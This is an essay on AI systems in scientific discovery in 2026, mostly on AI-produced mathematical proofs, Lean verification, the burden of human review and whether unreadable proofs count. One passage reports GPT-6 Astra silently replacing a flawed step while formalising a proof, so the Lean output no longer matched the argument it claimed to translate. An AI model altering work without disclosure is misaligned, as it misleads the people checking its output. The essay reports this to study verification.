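*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining agents and people in a single organised process. In its system, BLAZE, a person supplies a question and any constraints. Agents with different roles propose hypotheses, raise objections and run experiments on a computer. A permanent record links every claim to its evidence, the objections to it and any failed attempts. A project moves to the next stage only after it passes a quality check or a person approves it, and it goes back if an objection is unresolved. Yao and colleagues examined three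 completed cases, mostly to see what BLAZE had recorded, and acknowledge that the cases do not show that the system makes research more reliable or efficient.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, focus on the institutions around the projects. They expect AI scientists to explore far more hypotheses than people could, and fear that the results will overwhelm journals built for human output. They discuss machine-readable records of how AI contributed to a paper, automatic checks of its code, statistics and citations, and funding for unusual methods and independent replications. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment an AI system starts.

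BLAZE is the better answer to lost records and ignored objections. It does less about shared blind spots, since every project could follow the procedure and still use the same few models. Funding different methods, as Jimenez and colleagues suggest, addresses those blind spots directly. They are less convincing when they reserve the choice of meaningful questions for people, because their examples, Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, worked before AI existed and so don't show whether AI could do the same.

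People who approve agents' results would also have to keep up with the volume. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need about 160 working days to review what their agents produced in a few weeks, at three working days for each potential paper and experimental programme. People who had to approve everything would either delay the work or approve things they hadn't read. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore suggest that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. If 100 randomly chosen claims contained no errors, readers could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%, assuming the experts could recognise errors.

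### What would count as self-correction

The same kind of audit could test whether a population of agents can do without human critics. Researchers could plant errors in the agents' literature and then let them work for several months. The errors would include ordinary mistakes, a fabricated result that later work would rely on, and a false assumption that all the models already accept. The agents would have to find the errors, withdraw the affected claims and repair whatever they had built on them. They would also have to keep true claims that looked unlikely at first, since a community can avoid error by rejecting almost everything. People would measure the results but not tell the agents what they had missed.

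The withdrawn optimisation certificates suggest that agents could already handle some ordinary mistakes. The shared assumption would be much harder to correct, because a critic who holds it has no reason to object. Something other than the models' opinions would have to contradict it, such as a failed proof in Lean or an unexpected measurement, and the agents would have to take the contradiction seriously instead of explaining it away. Human scientists often fail at this for years, as Semmelweis's colleagues did, so a fair test would compare the agents with a human field that starts with the same planted errors.

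A swarm of AI agents working on mathematics could attempt this test with computers alone, but one working on biology would need laboratories where agents could repeat one another's experiments. People currently build, stock and repair those laboratories. Human scientists also depend on technicians, builders and taxpayers, so this dependence would not disqualify the swarm as a scientific community. However, the agents could correct their own mistakes only while people kept the laboratory running.

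## The AI proofs of 2026 and the work of checking and using them

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so an AI system can do much of the work without depending on anyone else. In 2026 such systems proved major results faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. Mathematicians' subsequent work with the proofs is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether AI can make breakthroughs alone.

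### From Erdős to Riemann

According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about distances came that month, and other results followed at shorter and shorter intervals.

| Announced | Result | Produced by | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to Erdős's conjecture | OpenAI model | Written proof |
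| 8 September | Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flows | OpenAI system | Paper and Lean proof |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI model | 722 papers, some with Lean proofs |
| 26 October | Local smoothing, the exponential time hypothesis and quantum chromodynamics | OpenAI models | Papers and Lean proofs, except for the physics |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A start-up's research system | Readable proof and Lean proof |
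| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Lean proof and a four-page note |
| 23 November | Fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra and three computer scientists | Written paper |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. OpenAI's system proved that a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time.

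*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes the results of 26 October. Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture holds that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than in the worst case. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October, using a new auxiliary equation, and the company had a Lean version the next day.

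The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short conditions. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every problem with *n* variables in about 2^(δ*n*) steps. Hundreds of papers had assumed this to show that other problems are hard. OpenAI's system proved it false, so researchers need to re-examine those conclusions. The physics result is a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Physicists are still reviewing it.

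### The October release in numbers

The 6 October release is the most informative because of its size. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it during the first four days and counted 372 problems. Some news reports counted 377 results.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a released result | 372, or about 9% |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
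| Solved only in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Other proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, all of them research problems that mathematicians had left open. An AI-made ranking put 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important in mathematics. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

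The proofs were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, the 372 results would have cost about $372,000, excluding failed attempts. An expert who read one of the 722 papers a week would need almost 14 years to finish.

If the withdrawals and repairs all concerned different problems, they affected just under 5% of the problems. The true error rate is probably higher, because few people could have read a long paper closely in four days. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. But mathematicians usually ask a few colleagues to look for mistakes before publishing, whereas OpenAI published hundreds of papers at once. About 216 of the problems had no complete Lean proof at the time, so people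 would have to find any mistakes in those solutions by reading them.

Some of the papers also depend on one another. One settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. Here AI built on its own results to reach one that mathematicians care about, but a mistake in either of the other papers could invalidate the proof.

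### What Lean leaves to people

A Lean proof lets people confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms without reading the argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the Riemann proof on the day of its release with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his log of the check, records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

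Claude only ran the programs that checked the proof it had helped to write, and dozens of other people repeated the work, so the check was not circular. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks used an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code.

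People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and some statements take much more work to check than others. The formal statement of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, an October result weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so an expert can check it quickly. A theorem about newly defined objects needs much more care, because a small mistake in a definition can make the theorem trivial or change what it is about. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet compared the October statements with the original problems. Torres reports that more than a month after the release, Kevin Buzzard noted that the recommended tests had still not been run on many of the results.

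A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

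Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger inequality would have to check it by hand.

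The researchers also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, a task no computer program can always solve. This result covers every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often a good model will mistranslate an ordinary paper. Their examples are better evidence of the practical problem, and the remedy they suggest is ordinary peer review.

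### Automatic formalisation

Until recently, few mathematicians would have attempted a formal proof of a major result, because translating it into Lean took experts years. AI systems can now do much of this translation, a process called *autoformalisation*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026 researchers at Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but their work was full of errors. In early September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and the result satisfied experts. By 9 November the same job took 30 hours.

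In early November the start-up Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The original proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers. AI also verified Harald Helfgott's proof, announced in 2013, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. That proof had grown to more than 500 pages.

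These cases weaken one part of the causal claim, because confirming a correct proof no longer depends on finding enough patient referees. AI can also find mistakes in proofs that nobody has formalised. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. A colleague of Vakil's had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

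The people who formalised Fermat's Last Theorem knew the original proof was sound and could build on Mathlib. Formalising a new AI proof can be harder, since the written argument may contain a gap that translation cannot fill. Quanta Magazine puts the share of October results with formal proofs at about a third, somewhat below the figure of 42%. By either figure, the model had not formalised most of the results when OpenAI published them.

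### How mathematicians and companies responded

OpenAI had consulted an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, notes that the group had already objected to private companies using unreleased models to get breakthrough results, which OpenAI then seemed to have done. The company says it drew on the group's advice in setting rules for revising and citing the papers. To host the papers, it was still looking for a venue that mathematicians would run and that would meet the group's guidelines.

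These administrative matters affect follow-up research. A mathematician who builds on a paper needs to know which version is current and whether OpenAI has withdrawn the paper. Outsiders would also need access to the model to test whether the same method solves related problems. OpenAI said it was working to release the model. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

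The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release as a whole, stating that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. The comparison is a fair reply to the sentence as written, since mathematicians had published most of these problems hoping somebody would solve them. But Ramanujan sent about 120 results to one willing reader, while OpenAI's release gave a whole profession far more than it could absorb. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

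Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem* (2026) reports that in mid-October OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science. The money went towards a $15 million programme involving the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had also promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people would try to understand major AI results. So within weeks of the release, OpenAI was spending millions on getting people to read and understand AI results, even though its model could prove theorems for a few hundred dollars each.

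OpenAI changed its approach for the three results of 26 October. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described the AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data" that still had to be converted into scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to study a result, and it did not seek academic credit for the discoveries. The experts recommended a different way to release each one:

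- **Local smoothing.** OpenAI published the written proof and the Lean proof straight away, as it had done on 6 October.
- **Exponential time hypothesis.** The paper is public, and three specialists are leading the work of verifying, studying and explaining it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane. The third, Ryan Williams, is an expert on the complexity of algorithms.
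- **Quantum chromodynamics.** A group of physicists decided to hold back the AI-written material and write up the result themselves.

With the phrase "raw research data", OpenAI came close to conceding that a finding isn't a breakthrough until people have worked on it. But it may have chosen those words partly to be conciliatory after the criticism of its earlier release. The arrangements are better evidence, because experts agreed to spend their time on proofs that Lean had already certified, so they evidently thought important work remained.

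Organising this work through a few shepherds also puts other researchers at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing them "creates asymmetry of information", since they see a result before their competitors do. The physicists may explain the result much better than the model did, but until they publish, nobody else can see their pieces of Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle.

### Follow-up research on the quasi-Riemann result

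The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a chance to watch researchers take up an AI finding. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function control how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. They all lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge of the strip, which narrows with distance from the real axis. OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the central line, this cleared an eighth of the strip on each side.

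The first improvement is dated 10 October, four days after the release. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, noticed that one of the numbers in the proof had been chosen for convenience. The method excludes all zeros with a real part above

*B* = 11/12 − ℓ/4,

where ℓ reflects the total size of some primes that the argument selects. OpenAI's paper used ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8, or 0.875. Increasing ℓ by 1/10,000 lowers *B* to 0.874975 without breaking any other step. By adjusting two more parameters, Liu lowered it to about 0.874957, and then proved that no further improvement is possible without a better estimate somewhere in the argument.

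The gain is tiny, but the paper also interprets the original proof. Its first part explains how the proof works and why it has to establish a weaker bound of 11/12 before it can reach 7/8. Liu's new bounds also have Lean proofs. Liu used OpenAI's Codex to help with the drafting, the references and the search for better bounds, and Claude to help audit the paper. With these tools, Liu understood and slightly extended an AI proof in less than a week.

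Other researchers followed with their own papers. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refines the bound using the same kind of argument, but its limit is still above 0.87. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* gave a proof based on the Gaussian numbers, which combine fractions with the square root of −1, instead of the number system OpenAI's model had used. It excludes zeros only above 599/600. A bound this weak is of little interest by itself, so the paper's value must be in its different method.

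Some researchers used OpenAI's 7/8 result cautiously. Hakimoglu-Brown (2026), in *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant*, studied a number that is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The result makes it possible to lower the best upper bound on this number from 0.2 to 0.13963, but the paper states its theorem as conditional on the result, so the theorem will still hold if OpenAI's proof is wrong. *A certified classical-strip comparison for the de Bruijn-Newman constant* (2026) goes further and confines everything that relies on the result to an appendix.

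Bikard's study of paper twins left open whether an AI label would attract readers or put them off. With the quasi-Riemann result, the label seems to have done some of both. The result attracted follow-up research faster than almost any human proof does, but some of the researchers who used it were wary of it. Their caution made more sense in October, when few outsiders had looked at the formal proof, than it would now.

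All of these results about the zeta function were out of date by 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis replaces all the bounds with 1/2. It also makes the de Bruijn–Newman constant exactly zero, because Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had already proved that it can't be negative. Researchers who build on AI findings therefore face a new risk that the next finding will supersede their work before a journal publishes it. What they learned about the methods is still useful. Alpöge recognised that one of OpenAI's proofs used a method related to one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the Riemann problem. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found derives from Stepanov's method.

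### Three proofs that needed different amounts of explanation

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that only a four-page note accompanied the Lean code for the Riemann proof. Alpöge had tried to produce a written version, but Torres reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge had not mastered all of it, and Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

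The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture needed far less work. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis in 2009, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof also has a Lean certificate.

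A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that always finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such an algorithm on 23 November. Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas before publication.

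All three results are correct, and AI supplied much of the reasoning in each. They differ in how much explanation they still needed once they were found. That seems to depend more on how long the argument is and how much theory it uses than on whether a machine produced it. An AI finding can therefore become a breakthrough within days if experts can read it. Whether a proof nobody understands counts as progress at all is a harder question, but it arises mainly for proofs like the Riemann one.

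### How far the systems worked alone

People had posed all of the famous problems, often decades earlier, and had stated them precisely enough for a model to attempt. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can answer important questions, but almost no evidence that it can come up with them. The proofs also drew on a great deal of earlier human mathematics, as Alpöge's use of Stepanov's work shows.

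The evidence that AI can work independently is much stronger for the search itself. Most of the October results came from a single prompt and a few hours of computing, so AI can make significant discoveries without an expert guiding it at every step. However, OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann proof, and without the other prompts outsiders can't tell exactly how much help each problem included. The Riemann proof depended on months of guidance. Alpöge chose the analogy with a simpler problem and steered the work towards it, and Claude then supplied many steps outside his expertise.

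After each discovery, people took over, with help from software. Programs checked the Lean proofs, AI agents wrote many of them, and AI helped Liu extend one of the results. People decided which results were worth studying and organised the groups that studied them. They may have done some of this out of habit or choice rather than necessity. Aaronson thinks that once mathematicians understand the ideas in the October papers, they could eventually do all sorts of new things with them, some of them practical. He adds that anyone content to do so could leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

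Nobody has yet properly tested how well AI agents do mathematics without people. A lab could give a population of agents the October papers, leave them alone for several months, and compare what they proved with what a similar group proved alongside mathematicians. The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem suggests that the agents working alone would prove something of interest. But the 2026 results don't allow this comparison, because people began to read and rework every major result as soon as it appeared.

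### Why other sciences may be different

Mathematics suits AI unusually well in one respect: proofs are quick to check, so an AI system can produce thousands of attempts and keep only those that work. But the results are unusually hard to put to use, because mathematicians usually need to understand a proof before they can adapt it, and the theorem itself may have no immediate use. For example, the quasi-Riemann result makes some tests for whether a number is prime fully certain, but faster tests that are almost certain already existed. A doctor, by contrast, can use a new drug without knowing how it works, once somebody has shown that it is safe and effective.

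Physics lies between the two. A proof that quantum chromodynamics exists would show that the theory's equations make sense, but not that nature obeys them, which physicists learned from particle accelerators. In Lean, people must judge whether a formal statement captures an idea. In physics, they must also judge whether the idea describes the world, and a proof checker can't help with that.

Biology depends even more on work outside the computer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature. An independent program had accepted the whole Riemann proof in slightly less time, putting its theorem beyond reasonable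 doubt, whereas the biologists had only a list of possible mechanisms to test.

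## Whether a result that no human understands is a breakthrough

*The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a blog post on AI and mathematics, describes two purposes of a proof, which are to establish that a theorem is true and to explain why. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does the first, but hardly anyone can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Their disagreement is partly about what "proof" means and partly about what mathematicians can do with a theorem they don't understand.

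### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

People who think a result must be understood to count as a breakthrough often cite the geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. He compared a bare collection of answers to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which beginners with a computer often make and then find they didn't really want.

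Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of approachable questions remained, and that people left because his papers were hard to read and because they wanted understanding and credit as well as answers.

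When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he changed how he worked, sending notes to about 1,200 people and explaining his ideas in many talks. Readers still reported spending three weeks on a single section. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) describes the school that gradually formed around his approach. Thurston concluded that even if one person could prove every theorem, they would be "wasted if nobody else learns them".

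This is one man's account of two fields, and the quasi-Riemann result had the opposite effect. That AI proof was long and difficult, but it attracted new papers within days. Thurston's experience also shows that human proofs can cause the same problem. He understood his own proofs very well, but nobody else had the background needed to follow them.

He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says people often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but objected that he had turned the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Lean now provides the reliability they wanted, although almost nobody can read the record it produces.

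De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even reliability depends on readers, because mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing, simplifying and using it. They expected that formal verifications of computer programs would never play the same role. Most human theorems don't gain this kind of trust either, since only "a tiny fraction" of published theorems are understood and believed by any sizable group, according to a remark of theirs that Koenig quotes in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (2014).

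Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* and later said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. The quick acceptance of the Riemann proof supports Lamport's position on trust. But mathematicians trusted Lean because people had spent years using it and checking it for faults, so a social process was still involved, applied to the program that checks proofs rather than to the individual proof.

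### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians debated a similar question fifty years ago. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by drawing up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showing that every counterexample must contain at least one of them. They then showed, with a computer's help, that each arrangement was "reducible", meaning that any counterexample containing it would imply a smaller one. This rules out a smallest counterexample, and therefore any counterexample.

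No one could check all the cases in the proof of the four color theorem by hand, and some mathematicians refused to accept it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be *surveyable*, or checkable by people, and that accepting this one would change what "proof" meant. Opinion shifted as the checks improved. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and still relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. Nearly all mathematicians now regard the theorem as proved, although a few still have reservations.

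Thurston thought the controversy mostly reflected a desire to understand and had little to do with doubts about correctness. Doubt seems to have mattered more than he allowed, since better checking later persuaded people without making the cases any more enlightening. If the Riemann proof follows the same course, mathematicians will continue to call the hypothesis proved and to look for a better argument.

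The precedent is weaker in one respect. Appel and Haken's strategy can be explained in a paragraph, and they left only the checking of cases to the computer. People are still working out much of the Riemann proof's strategy.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede would not call the Riemann code a proof at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives its readers reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word.
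2. A reader has those reasons only if she can follow the argument, so a proof must be intelligible, and mathematicians must be able to share it.
3. Nobody can follow the Riemann code, so people who believe the theorem because of it are taking the word of a computer and its operators.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, similarly conclude that no proof by a language model can ever give properly mathematical justification, even after a person or a program has checked it.

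One reply uses David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which matches what mathematicians now call a formal proof. By that standard, the Lean code is a better proof than most journal articles. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians officially adopted this definition but never wrote that way. Nesterov also compares proofs with computer programs. Everyone agrees that a neural network that plays chess is a program, even though nobody can explain how it chooses its moves.

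The usual way to reconcile Hilbert's definition with practice is to accept an ordinary proof if a formal one corresponds to it. But DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, argue that the formal proof must both represent the same theorem and follow the steps of the original argument. GPT-6 Astra's translation of a flawed proof about a cubic expression met only the first requirement, because the model replaced the mistaken step without saying so.

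A stronger reply is that mathematicians already take most theorems on trust. Thurston recalled learning as a graduate student that he could cite results his field accepted without reading every paper behind them. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge this but say that a mathematician could in principle check the proofs. It's unclear how much "in principle" allows. Someone reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 142 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann code. Mathematicians called the classification of finite simple groups a theorem even though no single person had fully understood it either.

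De Toffoli and Duede could rightly answer that reading every line is different from grasping the argument. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most mathematicians also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. But a person who doesn't know this may still have excellent reasons to believe the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede's argument therefore shows that the Riemann code lacks something valuable, but not that the theorem lacks justification. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, treated intelligibility as a demand on developers rather than part of a definition. He wrote that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on justifications they could follow.

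### Theorems as a proxy for ideas

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) accepts that machines can prove theorems but denies that theorems were ever the point of mathematics. Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes his own preprint on Garside theory, a specialised branch of algebra. Its main theorem was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, but Bessis's reputation came from another paper, which used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture.

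Bessis argues that mathematicians rewarded hard theorems with jobs and prizes because proving one used to be good evidence that somebody had found new concepts. AI weakens that evidence. In one of the essay's examples, a start-up called Math Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres. The result was about 200,000 lines of code with no clear structure for others to build on. Volunteers had been working for years on a more usable version, but they had less reason to finish it once the start-up had taken the credit for being first.

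Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, mostly agrees but doesn't treat every theorem as merely a proxy, because just knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable. If AI checked a huge number of cases to settle a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, Idrissi would be glad to know the answer but would still consider the work unfinished.

Critics suspect mathematicians of changing the standard because machines have met it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares the complaints about AI proofs with earlier decisions that chess and translation were not signs of real intelligence after all. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, replies that changing the standard is part of a mathematician's job. If someone learned to make gold cheaply, appraisers would lower its price, and nobody would accuse the appraisers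 of cheating.

Braverman's reply applies to the value of a proof but not to its correctness, which doesn't depend on the supply of proofs. The standard is older than Letovsky suggests, since Thurston stated it in 1994. Hiring committees and prize juries long rewarded theorems, but they now have a reason to apply this standard.

### What people can do with a theorem they don't understand

A theorem can be useful as soon as it has a valid proof. Mathematicians have spent more than a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and anyone can now delete those words. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*:

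|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), for *x* ≥ 2,657

Here π(*x*) is the true count, and li(*x*), the logarithmic integral, is the estimate. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes up to 10⁴⁰, and the formula limits the error to about 3.7 × 10²⁰, so the estimate is accurate to about 17 digits. People can use this guarantee without understanding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. In 1997 four mathematicians showed that the generalised hypothesis implies the theorem about sums of three primes, which Helfgott later proved without it. Because the generalised hypothesis is now proved, their paper is a complete second proof of that theorem.

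An answer alone can also redirect research. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it had access to a suitable classical function. Most experts expected that it could not, but OpenAI's October release included a proof that it can, so anyone trying to prove the opposite could stop immediately.

If a breakthrough is a finding that changes what others can know or do, these cases already make the Riemann proof a breakthrough. But they are the smaller part of what mathematicians hoped for, because the conditional theorems were written before the proof and use none of its ideas. People or AI would have to understand the proofs to develop the new methods that Aaronson expects.

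### Why correct proofs differ in clarity

Avigad gives a simple example of what a second proof can add. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

With 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², this gives 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying out both sides proves the formula but doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from.

The other proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The *norm* of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*². It's easy to show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. The mysterious right-hand side is the norm of (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*).

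The second proof is short because it uses an idea that mathematicians have already named and studied. Letovsky thinks that much of what people call comprehensibility comes from this kind of shortening. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky wrote software that searched programs for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a reference to a shared library. The same could be done for proofs, by using known concepts wherever possible and naming any recurring pattern. An obscure AI proof might then have a clearer equivalent that nobody has looked for yet.

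The Riemann proof may be a case of this. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, and he suspects most of them are unnecessary.

Length can't be the whole explanation, as Letovsky accepts. Programmers often shrink code for websites by removing spaces and meaningful names, which makes it much harder to read. A library also helps only the people who know it. Thurston listed several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent and the speed of a moving object. Number 37 on his list, a single sentence about a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", is very compact but useless to most students.

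### Testing whether a machine understands

If AI is to take over the understanding too, people need a way to tell whether it has succeeded. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". This definition, which Krenn and Champion quote in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, doesn't refer to feelings or to human minds. Someone who understands gases as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Similarly, someone who understands the second proof about squares can see at once that it also works for a product of three numbers.

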